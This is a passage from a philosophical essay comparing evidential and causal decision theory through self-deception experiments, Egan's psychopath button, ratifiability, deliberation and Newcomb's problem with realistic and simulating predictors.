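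The philosopher Alfred Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, thinks the second belief is unnecessary. He thinks the deniers' behaviour can be explained by just their wish for a healthy heart and their belief that a certain change in tolerance would be evidence of one. These can lead someone to try to change her tolerance without believing, at any level, that she is trying. Mele compares her to Ann, who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love but believes she is enrolling only because she wants to be a lawyer. Ann is wrong about her motive, but she need not also have a hidden belief that is right about it.

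On Mele's view, the same wish then biases what the deniers believe about their own behaviour. Quattrone and Tversky suggested that most people think they can't control when pain becomes intolerable. A student who wants good news might keep that thought in mind and pay less attention to how much her arm hurts. She would then falsely believe what she wants to believe, as many people do without anyone deceiving them. In an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda that Mele describes, women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than other women by an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. They need not have first believed the article and then talked themselves out of it.

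Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that a bias has to do more in the cold-water test than in Kunda's experiment. The women in Kunda's experiment only had to interpret evidence unfairly, whereas the students had to produce the evidence themselves. To hold on longer than she naturally would, a student must somehow register both her natural limit and when she actually stops.

This is a serious objection, but Mele may have an answer. If the wish for good news changes what the student counts as intolerable, she might not need to track her natural limit. She could take her arm out when the pain seems intolerable, as the experimenters asked, and still do so later than before without comparing the two times.

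Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also argue that Mele's view cannot make sense of failed self-deception. If self-deception is just a bias in what people believe, then a bias that leaves their beliefs unchanged is not a bias. Yet the nine admitters tried to get a good sign and mostly remained pessimistic. But Mele was explaining the sincere deniers, and he could say that the admitters knew they were trying to influence the test. That seems a natural description of them, whether or not it counts as failed self-deception.

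The speed of the answers in the Korean-character experiment is better evidence against a simple bias. If students had been searching each character for features that supported their guess, confirming it should have taken them longer. The strongly biased students confirmed their guesses unusually quickly, so Mijović-Prelec and Prelec thought these students were suppressing evidence instead of weighing it unfairly. The quick answers do not show that the students also knew the truth, since someone who barely looks at a character may not form any other opinion of it.

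Bodily reactions don't settle the matter either. Gur and Sackeim found that when people failed to recognise a recording of their own voice, the electrical properties of their skin often changed as if they had recognised it. Mele doubts that a skin response amounts to a belief, and notes that other researchers found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances. *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* raises the same question about people who received uncertain feedback. They may have half convinced themselves that they had done well, but their skin responses resembled those of people who were lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) reports that philosophers remain divided over whether self-deception is intentional.

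For decision theory, whether a denier can use a hidden belief matters more than whether she has one. If she unconsciously knows that she held on deliberately, but doesn't use this knowledge when she thinks about her heart, she will draw the same conclusion as someone who doesn't know.

### What a student should do in the water

The experiments show that many people will produce a sign of something they cannot change, and that they often misjudge their own part in producing it. It doesn't follow that people naturally reason as evidentialists. An evidentialist who can tell when the pain becomes intolerable should take her arm out then, because she would learn nothing about her heart by holding on longer. A causalist should do the same, because holding on longer hurts and does her no good. A student who knows what she is doing and holds on anyway is making a mistake according to both theories,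 at least if she cares only about her heart and the pain.

EDT and CDT give different advice to a student who can't tell where her natural limit is. In the example above, her chance of having a healthy heart is 57 per cent if she lasts longer and 30 per cent if she doesn't. If a healthy heart is worth 100 to her, then under EDT she should hold on unless avoiding the pain is worth more than about 27. Under CDT, she should still take her arm out. Counting how many students hold on cannot show which advice is right, because students can choose wrongly. EDT values an act for the news it actually carries, so evidentialists would also have to explain why the strongly biased students in the Korean-character experiment gained no confidence from confirming 76 per cent of their guesses on average.

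Some students may have had a causal reason to hold on, since feeling less worried about one's heart might be worth a few seconds of pain. Avoiding years of fear gave the Calvinist a similar causal reason not to sin. But the relief depends on the student not realising why she held on, so she could hardly plan to get it this way.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest a more general benefit. One good day's work on a dissertation makes almost no difference to whether a student will finish, so she needs another reward to keep going. If she takes each good day as a sign that she is the sort of person who finishes, she can reward herself long before the work is done. They think this works best if the part of the mind that gives out the rewards judges actions as an outsider would and ignores feelings and intentions, which are too easy to distort. Self-deception would then be a side effect of a useful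 system. A causalist could approve of having such a mind because it helps people achieve things, and still think that a student gains nothing by keeping her arm in cold water.

If the test had been genuine, an honest result could have told her whether to see a doctor. By unknowingly holding on past her limit, she would have hidden that information from herself, and the unhealthy heart she was worried about would have gone untreated.

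## The button that kills all psychopaths

In most of the cases so far, an act does a person the same good or harm whatever their type. Smoking gives Susan the same pleasure whether or not she has the lesion. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan described a case in which the effect of the act depends on the person's type. Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He thinks the world would be much better without psychopaths, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press it, and he would far rather live among psychopaths than die. Should he press the button?

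Pressing the button won't make Paul a psychopath, but if he already is one, it will kill him. Egan thinks it would be irrational for him to press it. *Egan and Agents* reports that informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly supported this verdict.

Suppose Paul thinks he has a 5 per cent chance of being a psychopath, and that pressing would raise it to 90 per cent. Killing the psychopaths and surviving is worth 10 to him, dying is worth −100, and leaving the button alone is worth 0 whatever his type. If *p* is the probability that he is a psychopath, the value of pressing is:

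10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10 − 110*p*

The expected value of pressing is 4.5 with his initial 5 per cent probability of being a psychopath, and −89 with the 90 per cent probability he would have after learning that he presses. Under CDT, the first figure seems to be the relevant one, because pressing has no effect on whether he is a psychopath, so it seems he should press. Under EDT, the second figure is relevant, so he should not press.

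The exam applicant could say that an afternoon off was better for her whether she had passed or failed. Paul has no such argument, because pressing is better only if he is not a psychopath, and pressing would give him evidence about whether the button will kill him. *Egan and Agents* therefore turns David Lewis's complaint about ostriches against causalists, arguing that Paul would be acting like an ostrich if he ignored this evidence.

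The rule of thumb also forbids pressing. Paul's odds of not being a psychopath are 19 to 1 before he chooses and would be 1 to 9 if he pressed, so the likelihood ratio of pressing is 1/171. But the rule doesn't depend on what the acts are worth, so it would forbid pressing even if that raised his chance of being a psychopath only from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. EDT would allow pressing in that case, because it forbids pressing only if his chance of being a psychopath, given that he presses, is above one in eleven.

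EDT gives the answer most people want here, but unless the tickle defence works, the same reasoning implies that Susan should not smoke.

Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if familiar cases like Newcomb's problem don't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. But it may matter that the better act for Paul depends on whether he is a psychopath, whereas the better act for Susan is the same whether or not she has the lesion. Someone could reasonably think that Paul should take into account what his choice indicates about his type, even if Susan should not.

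### A choice that still looks best once made

Richard Jeffrey, who introduced EDT, later proposed that a rational choice must be *ratifiable*. An act is ratifiable if, assuming one chooses it, no other act has a higher expected utility. Khan explains that the agent should judge the acts by the probabilities she expects to have once she has decided, not by those she has now.

Jeffrey meant his requirement to bring EDT closer to CDT, and it does so for the exam applicant. Taking the afternoon off looks better than working whichever act she assumes she has chosen, so taking it off is ratifiable and working is not.

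Paul has no ratifiable act. If he assumes he will press, pressing is worth −89 and refraining 0, so he would rather refrain. If he assumes he will refrain, his chance of being a psychopath falls below 5 per cent, pressing is worth at least 4.5, and he would rather press. Ralph Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, objects that Jeffrey's requirement would leave Paul with no rational choice, although refraining is plainly rational.

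Wedgwood allows that other situations may really be paradoxical, such as *Death in Damascus*, which Gibbard and Harper discussed in 1978. In Khan's version, Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written down where, and he is very good at predicting where people will be. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 to her, and making the journey is worth −1. Whichever city she leans towards starts to look like the place where Death will be.

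Philosophers call such decisions *unstable*. Under EDT, Tereza should stay, because she will probably die either way and may as well save the cost of the journey. Gibbard and Harper thought a causalist was right to find no stable answer. That seems easier to accept for Tereza than for Paul, who can keep himself safe by doing nothing.

### Updating on one's own inclinations

Some causalists deny that CDT tells Paul to press. The figure of 4.5 uses the probability that he gave to being a psychopath before he started thinking. If he finds that pressing looks better, he has reason to think that he will press, and so that he is a psychopath. The philosopher James Joyce argues that a causalist must keep recalculating with this new evidence until there is nothing more to learn. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius defends a similar theory, *deliberational causal decision theory*, which builds on Skyrms's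 model of how a person's inclinations change as she thinks.

Suppose Paul initially thinks he is 5 per cent likely to press. For his overall chance of being a psychopath to be 5 per cent, it must be about 0.5 per cent if he refrains. As he becomes more inclined to press, the figures change:

| Paul's chance of pressing | His chance of being a psychopath | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 9.4 |
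| 5% | 5% | 4.5 |
| 9.6% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 20% | 18% | −10 |
| 50% | 45% | −40 |
| 100% | 90% | −89 |

At 5 per cent pressing looks attractive, so he leans further towards it. By 9.6 per cent the attraction has gone. If he leaned any further, pressing would look worse than refraining and he would draw back. He therefore ends up undecided, with about one chance in ten of pressing. Tereza likewise ends up about 45 per cent likely to flee if Death is right 99 per cent of the time. (Khan gives 47 per cent, but the payoffs in Khan's table yield 45.)

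Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, accordingly says that CDT recommends pressing, but only in a superficial sense. But the updated theory doesn't recommend refraining either. At 9.6 per cent the two acts are equally good, so it gives Paul no reason to prefer the one that keeps him alive. If he does press, he should expect to die. On Joyce's version, if he had a random device set to the right odds, he could let it decide, though that hardly seems better than not pressing.

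In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) supports causal theories with the principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He argues that standard EDT violates this principle and standard CDT doesn't. An applicant who works all afternoon to get a good sign can foresee regret, since whatever she finds in the envelope, she will wish she had taken the afternoon off. Paul can't foresee regret in this way before he decides. He thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that he will come to value pressing at −89 and a 95 per cent chance that he will come to value it at 9.4, which average to the 4.5 he gives it now. But whichever decision he makes, he would then wish he had made the other.

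In some decisions, deliberation can settle at more than one point. Suppose psychopaths are afraid to touch the button, so that pressing it is a sign of not being one. If Paul is inclined to press, he thinks he is safe and becomes more inclined to press. If he is inclined to refrain, he suspects that he is a psychopath and becomes more inclined to refrain. Schwarz asks whether a rational person could end up at either point, only at one reachable by a suitable process of deliberation, or only at the best one, and prefers the last answer. But if "best" means having the highest expected value once one is there, Paul would make the same comparison as EDT, evaluating each option with the probability he would assign to being a psychopath if he chose it.

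*Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) also defends CDT against Egan's case and notes that unstable decisions have led many others to modify or reject the theory. Wedgwood, for example, would replace it.

### Comparing acts within each state

Wedgwood agrees with evidentialists that Paul should evaluate each act using probabilities conditional on his doing it. He supports this with an analogy to belief. It may be very likely that it is raining and you don't believe it is raining. But it would be irrational to believe this conjunction, because it would be false if you believed it. You should consider how likely a claim is to be true if you believe it, and likewise how likely an act is to turn out well if you choose it.

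Wedgwood agrees with causalists that people shouldn't choose an act because it is a sign of living in a pleasant world. In Tolkien's novel, the wizard Gandalf tells Frodo that nobody can choose the times they live in, only what to do in them. Wedgwood concludes that an act should be compared only with the other acts available in the same state of the world.

With two acts, he takes the average of their values in each state as a *benchmark* and measures how far each act is above or below it. If Paul is a psychopath, pressing is worth −100 and refraining 0, so the benchmark is −50. If he isn't, the values are 10 and 0 and the benchmark is 5. Wedgwood then weights the differences by the probability of each state given the act:

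| | Psychopath | Not a psychopath | Expected comparative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −50 | +5 | 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 5 = −44.5 |
| Refrain | +50 | −5 | 0.005 × 50 + 0.995 × (−5) = −4.7 |

Paul should therefore refrain. For the applicant, taking the afternoon off is above the benchmark and working is below it, by the same amount whether she passed or failed, so she should take the afternoon off. Wedgwood's theory agrees with CDT whenever one act dominates the others or the acts provide no evidence about the state. It gives the answer most people want for both Paul and Susan.

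Whether Paul should press depends on the benchmark. If he counted only how much better an act is than the worst one available, pressing would score 1 and refraining about 0.5, so he should press. Wedgwood uses the midpoint because it also reflects how far the worse act falls short.

Real decisions usually involve more than two acts, and he admits that this creates a difficulty. The applicant could also set fire to the examination hall, or do many other things that would be worth −1,000 to her whether or not she had passed. If she includes enough of these in the average, the benchmark is close to −1,000 in both states. Subtracting nearly the same number everywhere barely changes the ranking, so she is back to following EDT and working because it is a good sign. It would be very odd for the availability of these terrible options to change whether she should take the afternoon off.

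Wedgwood suggests leaving out any act that another act dominates, and any act that one is virtually certain never to choose. This deals with the arson, but even then, adding an option can change which of the others is best. Suppose there are three boxes and two possible states:

| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $900 |
| Box B | $2,000 | $0 |
| Box C | $0 | $1,800 |

Choosing A or B makes the second state 90 per cent likely, and choosing C makes the first state 90 per cent likely. If only A and B are available, A scores higher, at +305 to −305. If C is also available, A is ruled out because C is never worse than A and sometimes better. B then scores higher than C, at −710 to −810. Adding C therefore changes the chooser's decision from A to B, even though she doesn't choose C. Many decision theorists consider this irrational. Wedgwood replies that nobody can face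 both choices at once, and that a theory based on comparing the available acts should be expected to change its ranking when those acts change.

His way of excluding silly options also requires people to know that they almost certainly won't choose them. So Paul must predict what he will do while he is still deciding.

### Whether Paul can predict his own choice

The usual statement of Egan's case already contains such a prediction. If pressing would make Paul 90 per cent likely to be a psychopath, his overall chance of being one must be at least 90 per cent of his chance of pressing. He can therefore put his chance of being a psychopath at 5 per cent only if he thinks he is less than 6 per cent likely to press. The causalist's argument for pressing thus depends on Paul being almost sure that he won't press.

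In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), the philosopher Isaac Levi holds that people should not assign probabilities to their own options while choosing among them. His main argument uses bets. Suppose Paul prefers to refrain, and someone offers him a bet that pays 1 if he refrains.

1. He can accept the bet and then refrain, so he makes a profit at any price below 1.
2. The highest price he should be willing to pay is therefore 1.
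3. If a probability is what one would pay for such a bet, he must be certain that he will refrain.
4. But a person can only choose among acts that he regards as serious possibilities. If he is certain that he will refrain, pressing is no longer one of them, and he has nothing left to decide.

Levi says that the probabilities someone assigns to his own acts can't both guide his bets and leave him with a real choice, and that if they don't guide his bets they are a "useless epiphenomenon". He doesn't say that having them is contradictory. Wolfgang Spohn had argued in 1977 that such probabilities have no role in choosing, because a person picks the act he likes best, however likely he is to pick it.

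In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz objects that Paul may be willing to bet *and* refrain without being willing to accept the bet on its own. If Paul had any doubt that he would refrain, he would be paying 1 for a bet that could at most return his money. Levi answers that betting and refraining is a single option, which Paul couldn't have if he doubted that he could carry it out.

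Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, thinks the problem is measuring probabilities by bets. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would probably lie awake worrying, but that doesn't show that he now assigns no probability to falling asleep. A bet on one's own choice similarly changes the choice.

He also denies that being certain what you will do leaves you with no choice. You may be certain that you won't drink petrol with your dinner and still be able to drink it. And Paul needn't be certain that he will choose rationally. Even if he were, he might have to think for a while to find out what the rational choice was.

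Hájek also gives positive reasons to think that people can assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating. They have plenty of evidence about what they will choose, including how they chose before and which way they are leaning, and they often know more about this than anyone watching them. Suppose Paul reads a file about an unnamed man with a button, estimates how likely the man is to press it, and then discovers that he is the man. It would be strange if he then had to give up his estimate. Ruling out such estimates would also rule out other probabilities. If Hájek's wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday, then while he is deciding where to go, he couldn't have a probability for her worrying either.

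According to Hájek, Huw Price has suggested a compromise in which people keep such probabilities while deliberating but don't use them to choose, as a driver disengages an engine by pressing the clutch. Hájek welcomes this as a retreat from Levi's view, though he wonders what a probability amounts to if it plays no part in the choice. Price and Liu have since defended Levi's conclusion, arguing that we can't reflect on our own current states of mind as we would on someone else's. Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), agrees with Hájek that some of the arguments for the view fail, but thinks he has overlooked its most plausible version and the best argument for it.

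Hájek seems right that people can have probabilities for their own choices. Before deciding, Paul can surely think that he is more likely to leave the button alone than to press it. But the betting argument doesn't settle whether he should use that thought in deciding.

### The rule without self-prediction

If Levi is right, Paul assigns no probability to pressing, and so has no fixed probability of being a psychopath. That probability could be anything from 0.5 to 90 per cent, and the expected utility of pressing could be anything from 9.4 to −89. Hájek points out that a causalist then can't calculate an expected utility in cases like Egan's. Deliberational CDT would have nothing to update either, since on that theory deliberation is a change in the agent's probabilities for their own acts.

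EDT's calculation still works, because it needs only the probability of each type given each act. Levi accepts theories that use such conditional probabilities, but he rejects Jeffrey's version, which also assigns probabilities to the acts themselves. Jeffrey defined the probability of a state given an act as the probability of both divided by the probability of the act. Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic, which would suit Levi better. Paul can therefore still compare −89 for pressing the button with 0 for not pressing it, and leave it alone.

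Levi's argument rules out only unconditional probabilities for acts, so Paul may still believe that psychopaths are more likely than other people to press, and the rule of thumb still forbids pressing. But he can't work out from this how likely he is to be a psychopath if he presses. He would also need a prior probability of being one, and combining that with the two likelihoods would give him a probability of pressing, which Levi forbids.

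The exam applicant can avoid this problem by looking up in her records what fraction of the people who took the afternoon off had passed. The answer is one in three, and she can use that figure without asking how likely she is to take the afternoon off herself. A Calvinist has no records of who went to heaven, only his church's teaching about how the elect behave. He could still recognise a sin as a bad sign, but he couldn't tell how bad a sign it was or whether the pleasure of sinning outweighed it.

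## Newcomb's problem: the predictor and the two boxes

In Newcomb's problem, you face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor with a very good record examined you and predicted your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. Nothing you do now can change what is inside.

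The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and Nozick introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people are split about evenly on what it is. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one.

Your type here is your disposition to take one box or two. The predictor examined you before you chose, so she can only have noticed something about you that makes one choice more likely, such as how you tend to reason. You may not know which disposition you have, but you hope it is to take one box, because then the million is probably there. Some philosophers think you had in effect already decided when she examined you, even if you had never heard of the problem. Neal objects that people can reconsider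 a view and reach a quite different one.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

Let R be the probability that the predictor is right about you, whichever choice you make. The two choices then have these news values:

one box: R × 1,000,000

both boxes: (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking one box is better news than taking both if 2R × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,001,000, where R is the probability that the predictor is right, so R must be greater than 0.5005. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, taking one box has a news value of $900,000 and taking both has a news value of $101,000.

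So EDT recommends taking one box even if the predictor is hardly better than a coin toss. The required accuracy is low because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If the opaque box could contain only $10,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 55 per cent of the time.

If the predictor is better at predicting one choice than the other, EDT recommends taking one box as long as the probability of getting the million is more than one in a thousand higher when you take one box than when you take both. Neal imagines a predictor who is right about only 20 per cent of the people who take one box, but about 90 per cent of those who take both. Your chance of the million is then 20 per cent if you take one box and 10 per cent if you take both. EDT still recommends one box, although you would be giving up $1,000 for a box that is probably empty. Neal doubts that all evidentialists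 would follow this recommendation.

Nozick expected people to disagree only if the predictor was almost certain to be right. He presumed that everyone would take both boxes if it was right 60 per cent of the time. Neal thinks he was wrong, and an experiment published in 1992 by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky suggests that people disagree even without near-certainty. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. One box held 20 points. The other had supposedly held 250 points for 92 per cent of those who had taken it alone and 17 per cent of those who had taken both. On these figures, taking one box has a news value of 230 points and taking both has a news value of 62.5. Of the participants, 65 per cent took one box. But the program didn't exist, the points were worth only about a dollar, and the participants had little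 time to think.

### The argument for taking both

A causalist looks at what each choice would bring you, given what is already in the opaque box:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off than taking only the opaque one, whether that box is full or empty, so taking both dominates, however accurate the predictor is. A friend who could see into the opaque box would want you to take both, whatever she saw.

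Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about the problem objected that a dominance argument works only if the probability of each state is the same whatever you do. Evidentialists and causalists had the same disagreement about the exam applicant's free afternoon, and a larger prize doesn't settle it.

### Why the two-boxers are poor

*Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who has taken one box, and Chloe, who has taken both. Chloe points out that Erica would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both, whatever the prediction was. Erica agrees but still thinks she chose correctly, and she asks Chloe, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

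If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, people who choose like Erica leave with $900,000 on average, and people who choose like Chloe leave with $101,000. These averages are the news values of the two choices, so, as Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, someone who says that a rational choice is one with the highest average return has assumed that EDT is correct. He thinks Erica does better to argue that evidentialists predictably end up richer than causalists, and that the best explanation is that they follow better advice.

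In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replies for the causalists that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million". Chloe could have had $1,000 or nothing, and she took the $1,000. Erica took $1,000,000 when she could have had $1,001,000. Before either of them chose, the predictor had decided, based on their types, which of them could get the million.

Wells illustrates the reply with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer fills the opaque one if he judges that you have blue eyes. If blue-eyed people also happen to take one box more often than others do, they will be much richer on average, but nobody would conclude that leaving $1,000 behind made them rich. Wells says that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan to look for a property that one-boxers usually have, she is rewarding that property, as the observer rewards blue eyes.

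Wells does accept arguments from success if everyone has the same opportunities. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to put a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000 in a box. You can have the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who pay lose $2,000 on average, while people who don't pay gain $1,000, and this difference is due only to their choice.

Bluecomb shows that one group can be richer than another without having chosen better. Wells acknowledges that it differs from Newcomb's problem in one respect. You know the colour of your own eyes, so your choice gives you no evidence of what the observer did, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Erica's choice can be evidence of what the scan found, because she doesn't already know. An evidentialist can therefore agree with everything Wells says about blue eyes and still think Erica was right.

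Lewis didn't think his reply should convince an evidentialist, and he concluded that the dispute was "a standoff." He considered whether a predictor could penalize evidentialists the way Newcomb's predictor penalizes causalists. Suppose a predictor promises a million to everyone she expects to do whatever EDT forbids. The promise makes the forbidden act strong evidence of getting the million, so EDT would recommend the act it forbids, which is contradictory. The predictor could make evidentialists poor by surprise, but not through a policy she had convincingly announced. Evidentialists therefore never have to expect that being rational by their own standard will leave them poor. Causalists do expect this in Newcomb's problem, and evidentialists can consistently hold it against them.

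### Why the taunt fails against a smoker

Susan smokes because she believes that cancer is caused by a lesion, not by smoking. The abstainers around her are healthier on average, just as one-boxers are richer, but hardly anyone thinks this shows she made a mistake. The tickle defence gives evidentialists one way to explain why the two cases differ.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give another reason for treating the two cases differently. A causalist would gladly commit herself to taking one box if she could do it before the predictor examined her, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put the million in. But she would refuse to commit herself to not smoking, because no commitment could remove a lesion.

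A causalist can accept all of this. Once you are standing in front of the boxes, it is too late to make a commitment, and she will say that you should regret not having made one and then take both boxes. But the example explains why people find it natural to give one-boxers some credit for their money.

Neal has a less flattering explanation. Susan can picture the only two possibilities, that she has the lesion or that she doesn't, and she should smoke in both. In Newcomb's problem, nobody explains how the predictor manages to be right. Neal suspects that people who can't see what connects their choice with the prediction slip into what Shafir and Tversky call "quasi-magical thinking", and act as if they could influence what is in the box. In a different game, Shafir and Tversky found that some people chose one way while they were uncertain but would have chosen the other way whatever they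 had found out. Neal only speculates that the same thing happens with the boxes. His remedy is to describe a completely ordinary predictor.

### A predictor without special powers

Many philosophers have doubted that such a predictor could exist. Ahmed defends taking one box, but calls the problem science fiction that no real person has faced or ever will. In a chapter of *Newcomb's Problem*, an essay collection Ahmed edited, José Luis Bermúdez denies that cases of this kind ever arise. He challenges anyone who disagrees to describe one fully and to explain convincingly how a rational person could come to have the probabilities it requires. Neal takes up this challenge in a paper of August 2026.

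Neal's predictor sorts people into groups by facts such as birthplace, height and whether they have studied philosophy, and finds out how often the members of each group take one box. In one of his examples, 80 per cent of people belong to a group in which 5 per cent take one box, and the other 20 per cent belong to a group in which 55 per cent do. Out of a thousand people, 40 in the large group and 110 in the small group take one box.

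If the predictor expected everyone to do what most of their group does, she would correctly predict 73 per cent of the one-boxers and 89 per cent of the two-boxers. She can make the two figures equal by predicting one box for everybody in the small group and for a random 14 per cent of the large group. She is then right about 77 per cent of each, far above the threshold. With this predictor, taking one box has a news value of $770,000 and taking both has a news value of $231,000.

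To learn these frequencies, she has to deceive a large sample of people into believing that they face a predictor of a certain accuracy, perhaps by bribing witnesses. Asking people what they would do isn't enough, because they might choose differently with real money in front of them. If their choices don't allow the accuracy she claimed, she repeats the experiment with a lower figure until she can achieve what she claims and no longer has to lie. Neal admits that this would be expensive and unethical, but it requires nothing beyond present technology.

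It is harder to say whether you should trust the predictor's overall accuracy in your own case, given everything you know about yourself. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a predictor named Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and her classmates have just been jeering at someone for taking one box. The contestant takes both and finds the opaque box empty. She could have worked out before choosing that it was empty, so her choice was no evidence about it, and Neal doesn't consider this a real Newcomb problem.

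The predictor can avoid this by sorting people into groups they can't place themselves in, such as groups based on brain volume, or groups whose habits they know nothing about. Neal shows that you should then trust her overall accuracy. He also calculates what happens when you do have some relevant knowledge. In his most extreme example, the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time overall, but you should think she is 77 per cent likely to be right about you if you take one box and only 29 per cent if you take both.

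Neal counts this as a failure to meet the conditions of the problem, but he doesn't need to be that strict. The million is still 77 per cent likely to be there if you take one box and 71 per cent likely if you take both. Taking one box has a news value of $769,000 and taking both has a news value of $714,000, so EDT and CDT still disagree. Private knowledge removes the disagreement only if it almost completely screens off your choice from the prediction.

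The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* suggests a simpler method. If an experimenter could stop you from forming memories for a day, he could let you choose once and then fill the next day's boxes based on your choice. You would only need to be fairly confident that he had done this. The post also asks whether Calvinists who believed in predestination were already in a real Newcomb problem.

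Ahmed may still be right that nobody will ever face the boxes, since Neal doesn't expect anyone to carry out his scheme. Neal has a weaker answer to Bermúdez's challenge, which concerns a *rational* chooser. He accepts that perfectly rational people would all choose alike, so someone who knew that she was perfectly rational, and knew what rationality required, would learn nothing about the box by choosing. His answer therefore works only if a rational person can be unsure what her own reasoning will conclude, which seems reasonable given that people have argued about this problem for 57 years.

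### One prediction for a whole city

Neal thinks you should take both boxes when the prediction rests on statistics. He illustrates this with an impersonal version in which the predictor makes a single prediction for everyone. The predictor surveys the adults of Toronto. If most of them take one box, she puts a million in everybody's opaque box, and if most take both, she leaves every opaque box empty. You live in Toronto and know that 80 per cent of the city chooses the same way, but not which way.

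Suppose you start with even odds and think of yourself as a typical Torontonian. Your own choice is then 80 per cent likely to be the majority's choice. One box has a news value of $800,000 and both boxes $201,000, so EDT recommends one box, as before. But now Erica can't ask Chloe why she isn't rich, because two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers whichever sort of city Toronto is. If the boxes are full, one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000. If they are empty, one-boxers leave with nothing and two-boxers with $1,000.

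An evidentialist could revive the taunt by comparing many cities, half of each sort. The average one-boxer would then have $800,000 and the average two-boxer $201,000, because most one-boxers live in cities where most people take one box. Given that explanation, the difference looks more like good luck in where one lives than a reward for choosing well. The comparison across cities supports Neal's side more than the comparison within a single city does, because it reproduces the gap in average wealth that made Erica's taunt seem powerful.

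Something must explain why your choice tends to match the majority's, perhaps the climate, genes that many Torontonians share, or a book everyone in the city has read. Neal says you don't need to know which. If you knew exactly how these causes linked your choice to the prediction, you would take both boxes, just as Susan would smoke if she knew whether she had the lesion. Since this is true whatever the links are, you should also take both when you don't know them. He then applies the same reasoning to the original problem with a statistical predictor.

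The philosopher John Pollock had argued similarly that the predictor might rely on a gene. If a test told you which version you had, you would take both boxes whatever the result, so you should take both without the test. Ahmed replies, in a passage that Neal quotes, that the test changes the problem. Your choice is a sign of what is in the box only before the test, so there is nothing wrong with choosing differently afterwards. This position is consistent, but Ahmed would also have to apply it to a lesion that worked through people's decision rules without causing a craving they could notice beforehand. He avoids this by denying that such a lesion could exist.

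### A predictor who simulates you

Neal thinks a predictor would have to scan your brain and simulate your thoughts in detail to be right 9,999 times in 10,000, because your choice might depend on whether a certain memory surfaces or your pencil breaks. Group statistics can't produce that accuracy. Neal assumes that a simulation this detailed would be conscious. It would stand in front of simulated boxes and wonder what to do, just as you are now. So you can't tell whether you are the real chooser or the simulation.

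If you are the real chooser, taking only the opaque box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, "taking" only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real one. With even odds of being either, one box has an expected advantage of:

½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 499,500

R doesn't affect this calculation, which is causal. Neal concludes that CDT recommends taking one box here, as EDT does. The box's contents are no longer simply part of your type, because your choice might determine them.

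The argument works only if the simulation cares about the real chooser, since the simulation will presumably stop existing as soon as it has chosen. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for the simulation not to care, as it has nearly all of the real chooser's thoughts and can't be sure that it isn't her. If it cared only about itself, you could ignore the possibility of being the simulation, and EDT and CDT would disagree as before. Neal also calculates that if the predictor runs three independent simulations and goes by the majority, you should take both boxes with a probability of about 1 in 6,000, which raises your expected winnings by eight cents.

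Neal uses the simulation to explain away the appeal of taking one box when the predictor is almost perfect. People imagine a predictor who hardly ever fails, feel that they should take one box, and count this in favour of EDT. But if only a simulation could be so accurate, taking one box is also right under CDT. This argument depends on two large assumptions: that nothing else could be nearly as accurate, and that the simulation would be conscious. Many people who favour one box have surely never considered that they might be a simulation, so it is doubtful that this explains their preference.

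### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares think that you should take one box even if you are certain that you are not a simulation. Their *functional decision theory* (FDT) treats your way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes your beliefs and goals as input and outputs an act. Under FDT, you evaluate an act by imagining that this function outputs it wherever anyone or anything computes the function.

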